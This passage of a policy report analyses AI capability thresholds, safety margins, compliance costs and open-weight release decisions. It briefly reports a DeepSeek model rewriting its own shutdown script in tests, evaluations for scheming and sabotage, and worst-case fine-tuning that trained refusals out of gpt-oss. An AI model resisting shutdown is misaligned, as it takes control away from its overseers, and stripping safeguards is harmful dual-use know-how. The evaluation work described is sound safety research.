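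Each doubling of task length is also not an equal step in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. Progressing from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30 minutes to five hours. A margin of several hours lies in the steadier range, so this unevenness matters more for interpreting the historical trend than for setting a trigger line today.

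A more serious objection is that benchmark tasks are cleaner than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If the red line concerns what a model can do in the real world, a trigger line set in benchmark hours could catch models years too early, and the error would be far larger than any reasonable margin.

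METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR has seen similar exponential trends in other fields, but at different levels. The seven-month figure is therefore a fair illustration for cyberattacks or automated AI research, but it is very weak evidence about biology, where developers made their best-known precautionary decisions.

### Models treated as dangerous because nobody could rule it out

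In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a standard meant for models that reach its capability threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. ASL-3 requires stronger protection against misuse and theft of the model. Anthropic reported that Opus 4 clearly outperformed the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some proxy tasks, which stand in for parts of weapons work. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) describes tests that included trials of how much the model helped people plan to acquire a bioweapon, probing by experts, virology questions and attempts to evade DNA order screening.

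None of this established that Opus 4 had reached the red line. In *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the model was "close enough that we can't rule it out". The company did rule out the need for an even higher level of protection, and it could return the model to the weaker standard if further testing cleared it. It also said that acting early would let it develop and refine the protections before it needed them. If so, the protections had some value as practice for the next generation of models even if Opus 4 did not need them. Anthropic's later account still describes the decision as precautionary.

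OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025. It treated ChatGPT Agent, a system that can browse the web and run software for its user, as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, and activated the safeguards its policy attaches to that rating. It acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached "High", its red line for helping novices. One result behind the decision, reported in Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, was a score of four out of ten on a set of hard biology questions, compared with 1.5 for o3. Ten questions are far too few to place a model precisely within a safety margin. In August OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, the same rating for the same reason.

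In effect, neither company fixed the size of its safety margin. Both applied strict treatment unless tests ruled out danger, so the margin began just above the strongest model the tests could still clear. As models approach the maximum scores on the available tests, the tests clear fewer of them. Over-inclusion then grows even if nobody has decided to be more cautious, and the remedy is a harder test.

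A case from 2026 points the other way. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for the "dramatic acceleration" of AI research by AI, and the company gave METR access to internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's main result, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded that Anthropic's models already seemed to have crossed the threshold.

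Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, and METR's team had not expected much acceleration. If Cotra is right, the danger in this field was a warning that came too late. Outsiders can't judge for themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Researchers at both organisations also remained unsure how to interpret much of what METR saw.

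### Trials with novices

The best later evidence on the biology decisions comes from a laboratory experiment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, run by Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. Researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to work through tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They got equipment and goals but no instructions. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

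The participants with AI could use the Opus 4 series throughout and GPT-5 for about the last two weeks, with the safety filters switched off. The trial therefore tested one of the precautionary cases directly and another in part. Its main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a type used in gene therapy. Four participants with AI completed all three, compared with five without it.

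Another study from the same month found a very different result with novices who worked only at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI models multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| **In the laboratory** | | |
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
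| Completed cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| **At a computer** | | |
| Accuracy over all tests | over 17% | about 5% |
| Score on the Virology Capabilities Test | 27.7% | 5.1% |
| Score on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 10.4% |

The two results are compatible. A written test mostly requires knowledge, which an AI model can supply to a novice. In the laboratory, the novice also has to recognise wrong answers, keep cells free of contamination and notice when they look unhealthy. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models often recommended incorrect DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task, and people who used them more did no better at cell culture.

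Hong and colleagues did find some signs that AI helped. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked and finished cell culture about six days sooner. After the trial, the researchers combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

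### Was the caution wrong?

The laboratory trial makes it less likely that Opus 4 had reached its red line in the summer of 2025. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of participants with AI would complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% did. A developer who inferred the danger from written tests alone would have overestimated it. But the trial's finding of "no significant difference" is much weaker evidence of safety than it sounds.

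So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Assuming the usual 5% rate of false positives, someone who had thought there was a 50% chance that AI doubles a novice's odds should lower that estimate only to about 40% after seeing no significant result. For a tripling, the same starting estimate should fall to about 22%. A trial would need almost 900 participants to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling, by a standard calculation.

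The trial's participants and conditions also differed from those that worry developers. Participants could not study outside the sessions or ask anyone for help, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture of their work to it. A determined group could practise for longer, recruit someone with laboratory experience or connect the model to specialised biology software. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as an estimate of the worst case. OpenAI tried to measure something closer to the worst case by training its open-weight gpt-oss models to be better at biology, but that doesn't reproduce laboratory work. However, participants in the trial did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the trial simplified some tasks, so novices outside it might do worse.

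Even a perfect trial would not fully answer the question, because neither company defines its red line with a number. If AI made success exactly 1.4 times as likely, nobody could tell from Anthropic's definition whether that counts as "significantly" assisting a novice.

A precaution can be the right decision even if it later proves unnecessary. When the harm averted is 100 times the cost of the precaution, 99 in 100 precautions at the edge of the margin can be unnecessary under the stopping rule. To show that the margin is too wide, critics need evidence that fewer than one in 100 models at that edge is dangerous, and a few harmless models are almost no evidence of that.

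The record contains three precautionary decisions in biology, covering Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and gpt-5-thinking. All three models would turn out to be harmless 97% of the time if one model in 100 near the threshold were dangerous, and 73% of the time even if one in ten were. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 100 is dangerous, researchers would need to examine about 300 of these models and find none dangerous. This would take 20 years at 15 models a year, roughly the number that Kumar and Manning expect near the frontier, and longer if related models share the same weaknesses and so don't count as separate evidence.

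Evidence about a single model also comes late. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, about nine months after the release of Opus 4, and by then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. A finding that the older model was harmless could justify removing its safeguards, but users who wanted the best model would already have switched to one the trial had not tested.

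## What does compliance cost for a model that poses no such danger?

The EU Code's basic duties apply to every covered model, however low it scores, so a developer would have paid part of the cost of compliance even if the threshold had not wrongly caught its model. Most published estimates cover these basic duties, which cost little compared with building a frontier model. These estimates largely leave out the safeguards, repeat assessments and delays that the margin adds, which probably cost more.

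### What the EU Code requires

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* contains ten commitments. The table groups the main duties by who must meet them and how often, and shows what changes when a model falls within the safety margin.

| Duty | Falls on | When | What the margin adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written safety framework | Company | Once, then a review at least every 12 months | Little |
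| Full risk assessment, with evaluations | Each model | Before release and after material changes | Another round |
| Outside evaluators | Each model | Before release, with free access afterwards | Possibly another round |
| Model report | Each model | Before release, then at least every six months for the company's most capable models | A revised report |
| Security against theft | Mostly the company | Set-up, then upkeep | A stricter standard under some company policies |
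| Incident tracking and reporting | Mostly the company | Continuously, with a first report due within 2 to 15 days of learning that a model was involved | Nothing |
| Filters, refusals, staged access | Each model | As long as the developer offers the model | Probably most of the cost |

The full assessment covers at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. Testers must try to get as much out of the model as the relevant attackers could. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, and at least one developer already allows that much time. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that the longest continuous access one company gave an outside evaluator before release was between three and five weeks.

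The recurring costs depend on how often a developer changes its model. If a deliberate change, such as adding access to new tools, seriously weakens the original case that the risks were acceptable, the developer must finish a new assessment and report before releasing the change. A company that improves its models every few weeks could have to do this often, although it may reuse any parts of the earlier assessment that still apply.

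The developer of a harmless model avoids some of these costs. The model is unlikely to cause a serious incident, so the developer pays for the tracking system but seldom for incident reports. The security commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one that anyone can already download. The Code also reduces some duties for models similar to one already assessed as safe.

### What the basic duties cost

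The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, estimated the cost of compliance per model in detail in its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). EU legislators were still negotiating the AI Act at the time, and the analysis used the strictest draft under discussion. It covered models trained with 10^24 to 10^26 operations. The estimate for models above 10^26 was a projection, because The Future Society knew of none that large.

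| Training compute (operations) | Internal evaluations | Outside evaluations | Documentation and quality management | Total | Share of investment in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €363,000 | €101,000 | €360,000 | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €483,000 | €138,000 | €360,000 | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

For the internal evaluations, The Future Society assumed five extra staff on San Francisco salaries for three months, and a third more time for each tenfold increase in compute. The documentation figure draws on the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment of the AI Act, which dealt with high-risk AI systems such as those built on top of a general model. The Future Society estimated the price of outside evaluations from conversations with experts and costs in comparable industries, and allowed for a model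 failing its first evaluation and needing a second. Academics and non-profits did most of this testing in 2023, and The Future Society did not think their prices showed what a mature market would charge.

The percentages are small partly because The Future Society counted the full purchase price of the chips against each model, although developers can reuse chips. If the same chips and related hardware served five models, compliance's share of the investment would rise from 0.07% to about 0.3% at 10^26 operations and from 1.34% to about 1.8% at 10^24, which would still be a minor expense. Even if the estimate for a 10^26 model were too low by a factor of ten, compliance would cost €14 million on an investment of nearly €2 billion.

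A thorough biology evaluation could use up much of that allowance for error. Hong and colleagues set aside nearly 24,000 hours for the 153 participants in their laboratory trial. At an assumed $20 an hour, paying them would cost about $480,000, excluding laboratory space, materials and staff. A trial of 900 people, roughly the number needed to reliably detect a doubling of the odds of success, would cost $2.8 million on the same basis. The Code mentions such studies as one possible method but does not require them.

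*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeats an estimate that the AI Act could account for up to 17% of the cost of an AI system, and another of up to €400,000 for some types of system. Neither estimate was for frontier models. At 17% of The Future Society's figure for investment in GPT-4, compliance would cost €78 million, about 75 times what The Future Society expected.

American estimates are usually given in hours. For *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, asked several language models to read New York's RAISE bill and estimate the hours needed to comply. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours for a frontier company's first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours for each year after that. At $100 an hour, the first year would cost $107,000 to $281,000 and each later year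 $28,000 to $160,000. Estimates in hours leave out the computing power used in tests and the fees of the outside auditors the bill would have required.

New York has since changed the law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Hochul objected to the bill's "broad compliance obligations" and that amendments align the act with California's from January 2027. The language models' cost estimates therefore apply to a version of the law that will not take effect. The amended act adds a disclosure statement, with a provision to defray the regulator's cost of administering it, according to the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.

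Rinehart and The Future Society estimate similar amounts of compliance work but draw opposite conclusions. The Future Society's estimate of five people working for three months comes to about 2,500 hours, which is within Rinehart's range. The Future Society called the cost negligible and recommended stricter rules, while Rinehart warned of a "bureaucratic burden". The Future Society's cost estimate is several times Rinehart's because it includes specialist salaries and outside evaluators. The two estimates aren't fully comparable, since one is per model and the other per company. But critics and supporters of these laws disagree much less about how many hours compliance takes than about whether that work improves safety at all.

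### The dispute over paperwork

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, distinguish process rules from substantive rules. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by making them register a model or report on its risks. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with a model. Casper and colleagues accept that registration rules with a compute or cost threshold will sometimes make companies do more paperwork than regulators intended, but consider this "practically negligible" next to the large-scale risks of AI.

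They propose 15 measures to produce evidence about AI risks, including internal and outside risk assessments, security documentation and incident reports. They answer the objection that these measures are too burdensome by saying that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have publicly committed to even the most demanding practices. They rely on this comparison and give no cost figures. The Future Society's estimate supports their answer for large developers.

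The argument covers most of the basic duties in the EU Code, but not keeping a model off the market or blocking users' requests. Casper and colleagues accept that limits on deployment require "careful cost-benefit analysis". Most of what a capability margin adds is substantive limits like these, so someone could agree with them entirely and still think a wide margin too burdensome. Staged release is hard to classify because Casper and colleagues count it among the practices that developers have already promised, but it also keeps some users away from a model during each stage.

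Rinehart's argument that official figures are too low also concerns paperwork. For *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), he told three language models to act as compliance officers and compared their estimates for three rules with the government's. Two of the rules came from California's privacy law, and the third was a federal proposal that developers of advanced models report to the Commerce Department every quarter.

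| Rule | Official hours, first year | ChatGPT | Claude | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: privacy risk assessments | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 (with Grok) | 400–580 (with Claude) |
| California: automated decisions | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–640 | 480–730 |
| Federal: reports on advanced AI | 333 | 280 | 1,140 | 380 |

Claude and Grok gave higher figures than the government for all three rules. ChatGPT gave a lower figure for the federal rule, and its ranges for the Californian rules began below the official figures. Rinehart's case is stronger for later years, when all three models' estimates for the Californian rules were higher than the state's. But the models were trained on much the same writing, so their estimates are not independent. Rinehart, who calls all these estimates "heroic", had no record of actual spending to compare them with.

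The official federal figure is also weak. The Commerce Department expected the rule to take 5,000 hours a year and affect between zero and 15 companies. Rinehart's figure of 333 hours per company assumes all 15 are affected, but with only five it would be 1,000. One critic, the head of a cryptocurrency payments company, thought the rule could cost a company $570,000 to $815,500 a year. That is $1,700 to $2,400 for each of the 333 hours, so either the work would take far longer than officials thought or the critic's figure is much too high.

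Official estimates of paperwork have been badly wrong in both directions. Rinehart cites a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that found one estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours. Agencies often relied on an analyst's personal judgement and had few ways to check the result later. These errors are a good reason to distrust any single official estimate, but they don't show that official estimates are usually too low.

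How much a rule adds to a developer's costs also depends on what the developer would do without it. California's SB 53 contains a finding, reproduced in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), that the major developers "have already voluntarily established" safety frameworks. A company that has never written one can copy the framework METR (2025) put in the public domain, which should reduce the cost of drafting. The Future Society tried to count only work beyond existing practice, while Rinehart asked how long compliance would take, which can include work a company already does. Subtracting voluntary work assumes that companies would have continued it. If competition would have led them to stop, the rule is responsible for both the cost and the benefit of continuing.

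Anthropic endorsed SB 53, praising it for leaving developers flexible in how they implement safety measures, and has published the framework the law requires. The endorsement suggests that a large developer finds the burden tolerable, but it does not show how much the company spends on compliance.

### Which costs AI could reduce

AI may make the paperwork cheaper still. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, expect AI agents to do many of the tasks such rules require, including running safety tests, preparing reports, watching for incidents and corresponding with regulators. They propose that some rules take effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work. Their proposal would suit the basic duties better than those the safety margin adds, because an agent can write a report in an hour but can't shorten an eight-week laboratory trial with novices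 or guard a data centre.

O'Keefe and Frazier also separate administrative costs, such as paperwork, from the cost of changing the product. The second kind can be large in nuclear power, where, according to estimates they cite, quality requirements account for 23% of the cost of concrete and 41% of the cost of steel. These percentages don't apply to AI, where a developer can copy a filter from one model to the next at little cost, but they show why counting only paperwork can miss most of the expense.

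### Another round of testing, and the wait

By The Future Society's figures, internal and outside evaluations of a model at 10^26 operations cost roughly €1.05 million in total. If all of the 15 or so models a year that Kumar and Manning expect near the frontier fell inside the margin and needed a second full round, the industry would spend about €16 million a year on repeat assessments. A wide margin would be affordable if that were its only cost.

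The wait may cost more than the tests. Suppose the second round delays a release by 20 business days, or four weeks. The Future Society estimated that a 10^26 model would take nearly €2 billion. If the developer could have earned 10% a year on that money, four weeks of delay costs about €15 million. This is the high end, because the chips can train another model or serve an older one in the meantime. If the delay ties up only the year's wages and energy, the cost falls to about €0.4 million. A late launch would also lose revenue, by an amount that depends on what competitors release in those weeks. The frontier advances by about a quarter of a doubling in four weeks, given the doubling time of 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues reported.

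Good planning can prevent much of the delay from ordinary testing, since evaluations can begin before training ends. Delay from the second round is harder to avoid, because the developer learns that the model has crossed the trigger line only when results arrive, often close to the planned release, and then has to add safeguards before testing them. A developer who expects a model to land in the safety margin can prepare safeguards early, and reusing them makes compliance less expensive for the next model that lands there.

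Salaries also understate the cost of the extra testing. O'Keefe and Frazier define a rule's opportunity cost as what a company's resources would have earned in their most productive use, minus what they actually earned. Testing whether a model can help with weapons takes specialists, and The Future Society budgeted for two of them at about €425,000 a year each. If they spend another month on a harmless model, they may have less time for a dangerous one. Over-inclusion could then reduce safety, unless the company can hire more specialists or automate their work.

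### Harmless requests that filters block

Most safeguards on a hosted model refuse or block some user requests. Filters recognise dangerous requests by their content, so they also block some harmless ones, particularly from people whose ordinary work involves similar subjects. For example, a virologist asking how a virus enters cells uses much the same words as someone planning to misuse the answer.

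Suppose, using invented figures, that users send a model 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are malicious. A filter that stops 95 of the malicious requests and one in every 1,000 harmless ones would block about 10,000 harmless requests a day, making up 99% of everything it blocks. Even an accurate filter would block mostly harmless requests here, because they are so much more common than malicious ones.

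An average error rate of 0.1% across all requests can mean a much higher rate in one field. If 2% of requests concern biology and all the mistaken blocks fall on them, the filter wrongly blocks 5% of biology requests. A laboratory that sends 100 such questions a day would lose five of them, while someone asking for recipes would be unaffected. Readers can judge a published error rate only if they know whether the developer measured it on general traffic or on requests from the affected field.

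If each mistaken block wastes three minutes of a user's time, the 10,000 blocks waste 500 hours a day. At $100 an hour, that is about $18 million a year, more than ten times The Future Society's estimate for all the basic duties on a 10^26 model. With the same traffic, the wasted time would cost less than those duties only if the filter blocked fewer than about one harmless request in 13,000. The three-minute figure is the weakest assumption, because some users would rephrase the question in seconds or ask another model, while others might give up on a useful experiment.

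If a model is dangerous, the 95 correct blocks could justify all of this. A model wrongly caught by the threshold could not have given help that reached the red line, so blocking its few malicious users prevents little of the harm the margin is meant to prevent. Its harmless users still lose as much as a dangerous model's would. If the filter is itself an AI model that checks the main model's output, the developer also pays to run it for as long as it offers the main model.

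Better filters would reduce these losses. The Code's preamble encourages developers to find methods that reduce biological risk "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", and recognises that such precision takes more technical effort. The Code's measure on safeguards requires them to withstand attack but does not limit how many harmless requests they may block. The developer would pay for the extra precision, while much of the benefit would go to users. Developers have a commercial reason to improve their filters when blocked customers can leave for a competitor, but that reason is weaker for a small group such as biologists, who may matter more to medicine than to a company's revenue.

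A developer can also let verified users past the filter, since the Code lists access for vetted users among its examples of safeguards. A biologist at a university might then spend an hour registering once and have few requests blocked afterwards. But people without institutional backing, such as independent researchers and students, would find it hardest to qualify.

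## Why do wide margins fall hardest on open-weight releases?

Developers can enforce filters, account checks and verified access only while a model runs on their own servers, not when people download the weights and run it themselves. A hosted model inside the margin can therefore still reach the public with safeguards. The developer of an open-weight model can publish it unprotected, delay it, try to remove the dangerous abilities, or keep the weights private. If the model was in fact harmless, delaying, weakening or withholding it deprives people of far more than a filter would.

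### What a download removes

| Protection | Hosted model | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on requests and answers | The developer applies them to every request | Users can run the model without them |
| Refusals learned in training | Users can try to get round them but usually can't retrain the model | Users can train them away |
| Account checks and bans | The developer can shut out a suspicious user | The developer doesn't know who the users are |
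| Monitoring | The developer can watch for new kinds of misuse | The developer learns only what becomes public |
| Later corrections | The developer can add safeguards or withdraw the model | Corrections reach only people who download a new version |

*DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports a test of a DeepSeek model by Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. The model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them. Anyone who judged the weights by the hosted service would have underestimated this behaviour by a factor of more than three.

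A model's refusal behavior is part of its weights, so it is included in a download, but it is easy to remove. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) removed it from gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, where they worked. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it hardly ever refused one, and it kept its general abilities.

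An open-weight model also needs a margin that covers a longer period. A hosted model's margin only has to last until the developer can respond to a better way of using the model, but an open-weight model's margin has to cover every improvement that people will ever make. The model that climbs from 74 to 83 in the first example is therefore a correct catch if its weights are open.

The margin should be wider when elicitation gaps are larger and narrower when the duty is more expensive. The stopping rule from the worked example shows how these effects combine. Suppose, again with invented figures, that open weights raise the mean elicitation gap from 5 points to 8 and its standard deviation from 5 to 7, and that withholding a model costs ten times as much as safeguarding it. In the last column, the cost of safeguards for one hosted model is set to 1.

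| Release | Harm averted ÷ cost of duty | Best margin (points) | Models wrongly caught, of 50 | Total cost of those mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted | 100 | 16.6 | 19.3 | 19 |
| Open-weight, same harm averted | 10 | 17.0 | 14.3 | 143 |
| Open-weight, ten times the harm averted | 100 | 24.3 | 33.2 | 332 |

More of the models near the threshold become dangerous once people can retrain them, but withholding a harmless model's weights loses ten times as much as putting unneeded safeguards on a hosted one. If withholding averts no more harm than the safeguards do, these two effects nearly cancel, and the best margin is about as wide as it is for hosted models. It catches fewer harmless models, but the total loss from restricting them is about seven times as large. If withholding averts ten times the harm, because nobody can recall released weights, the best margin covers all fifty models,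 33 of them harmless. Much of the dispute over open weights is about how much worse a mistaken release is when nobody can reverse it.

A safety margin in one field also affects every other use of an open-weight model. If a hosted model tests close to the red line in biology, its developer can filter biology requests without affecting programmers and translators. A developer who withholds a model's weights because of the same result withholds them from everyone, including those programmers and translators.

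### Delaying, weakening or withholding

A delay is useful only if something changes in the meantime. More testing may show that the model is safe to release, or defenders may use the time to fix the software it could attack. If neither happens, the developer faces the same decision later with an older model.

Removing the dangerous abilities would solve the problem if it worked reliably. OpenAI filtered hazardous content out of the data for gpt-oss and roughly halved several sets of biology-related material. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model whose biology data had not been halved. The two had similar general ability, and gpt-oss did about as well in biology as that ability would suggest, so the reduction had no substantial effect. Halving data is a mild measure, and a stricter one might do better. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights*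 (2026) treats separating dangerous knowledge from general intelligence as an open research question.

Alibaba and Tencent recently announced that they would reduce the cyberattack abilities of their advanced models because of the risks of releasing weights, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网). Attackers and defenders both look for weaknesses in software, so a model that is worse at attacking may also be worse at defending. If such a model would never have reached the red line, its users lose that ability needlessly, and counts of delayed or withheld releases don't include that loss.

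A developer who withholds a model's weights can still publish them later, but can't take them back once they are published. This favours waiting whenever more evidence is on its way. The argument weakens as the model ages, because people may no longer want the model by the time the evidence arrives.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI had planned to publish gpt-oss in July 2025, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release that month to allow more safety tests. He pointed out that the company could not pull the weights back once they were out. OpenAI published them in early August.

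Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which is a poor measure of what a determined attacker could do with it. Wallace and colleagues tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure, harmful data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could retrain the model but not build a similar one from scratch. They then acted as that attacker, retraining the model with OpenAI's best methods of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers.

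For biology, they gave the larger version of gpt-oss a web browser and trained it on published and internal datasets. They also had o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, insert errors into laboratory protocols for gpt-oss to find. For cybersecurity, they used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. The model had a terminal, hacking tools and a browser that blocked sites with solutions.

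| Comparison | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the harmful training | Large gains on many tests, partly because the model stopped refusing | A slight gain on professional-level challenges, within the statistical uncertainty |
| With o3 | One point better on one internal test and worse on the rest; about equal on outside tests | No better on any test |
| With other open-weight models | Generally the most capable; about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's R1 on outside tests | No comparison |
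| On the hardest practical tasks | Below human experts at finding errors in protocols | No success on simulated networks without hints |

Other methods added little. Letting several copies of the model vote on an answer did not help in biology, and none of the extra methods tried in cybersecurity added more than four percentage points. By extrapolation, the model would have needed 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code for weaknesses, but would probably expose an intruder on a live network.

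OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" capability threshold. The retrained gpt-oss was mostly no better than o3, so it was presumably below the threshold too. It also added little to what people could already do with other open-weight models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss, though the company also considered things such as which threats were realistic and what safeguards were available.

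The harmful training closed only part of the elicitation gap before release. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and their tools simple, and that an attacker could add back the material OpenAI had filtered out. The finding that extra attempts hardly helped may not apply to newer models, since AISI found that the newest ones gain most from larger budgets.

A wide margin could have changed the decision to release gpt-oss. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, from the same family as o3, as "High" in biology weeks before it published gpt-oss. A rule that covered every model within one generation of the "High" threshold would probably have covered gpt-oss too. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which tested stronger models, offers weak evidence that this would have been a mistake.

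Such a study would cost at least a million dollars if the developer spent as much on computing as the imagined attacker. That is about as much as The Future Society's estimate for all the evaluations of a model at 10^26 operations. The expense could still be worthwhile, because the study may let the developer release a model that a less thorough test would have left inside the margin.

### Inkling and the comparison with other open models

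In July 2026, Thinking Machines Lab explained how it had decided to publish the weights of two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. Because neither was among the most capable models of its time, the company mainly asked whether publishing them would add material risk beyond that of open-weight models already available.

It gathered evidence in three ways. Its internal tests covered weapons and cyberattack, including whether the models could apply their knowledge in realistic settings. They also covered a broad range of other misuse, and harmful requests in text, images and audio across 17 languages, each paired with a similar-looking harmless request. On all of these tests, the models' results were similar to those of other open-weight models.

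Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous capabilities in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model detected it was being tested. Scale AI probed for general misuse, and Handshake AI examined how the model responded to vulnerable users, including children and people at risk of self-harm. The company also ran a fine-tuning study to find the models' worst-case capabilities, as OpenAI had done.

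The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk. It did not rely on a similar score alone, because a model can be easier to misuse than others with the same abilities. It also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, ease of customisation or accessibility made harmful use easier. These features are sensible to consider but harder to measure than test scores, so two careful developers could reach different conclusions about the same model.

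The conclusion compares Inkling with other open-weight models but doesn't state how far Inkling is from a red line. A regulator using a capability margin could not tell from this comparison whether the margin should have included Inkling.

### DeepSeek's three tiers

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its systemic risk policy, which applies a safety margin specifically to the release of weights. The policy covers four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek assigns each new model to one of three tiers in each area separately and does not use an overall ranking, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

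| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Red-line analysis, safeguards, tests without guardrails and committee approval |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading frontier models | A red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, and committee approval |

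According to 程's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026), L2 models should preferably have safeguards that keep working after release, and DeepSeek will consider releasing them in phases. The committee has at least seven members from the company's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and may invite outside experts. Approval for the hosted service doesn't extend to the weights. *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that if DeepSeek finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, substitute another version or remove dangerous abilities.

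A model's tier depends on how it compares with its competitors, so the tier can change while the model stays the same. If a rival publishes a stronger open-weight model, a DeepSeek model in L2 may drop to L1 and no longer need a red-line analysis. Only that analysis assesses how dangerous the model is in itself. It draws on red lines from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which are based on where a model runs, who might misuse it and what it would enable them to do.

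A model that reaches L3 in any one area faces the strictest condition for all of its weights. If a model had a 10% chance of reaching L3 in each of four areas, and those chances were independent, it would have a 34% chance of reaching it in at least one. The real figure would be lower because a model that is good at one thing is often good at others, but each area added to such a policy still subjects more models to the strictest condition. A harmless model that reaches L3 can still be released if the analysis places it far enough below the red line.

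Nobody outside DeepSeek can tell how far that is. ChinaTechNews reports that the company relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and has not committed to publishing its full analyses. Depending on how cautious the committee is, it could use the rule to withhold almost every frontier model or to approve them all.

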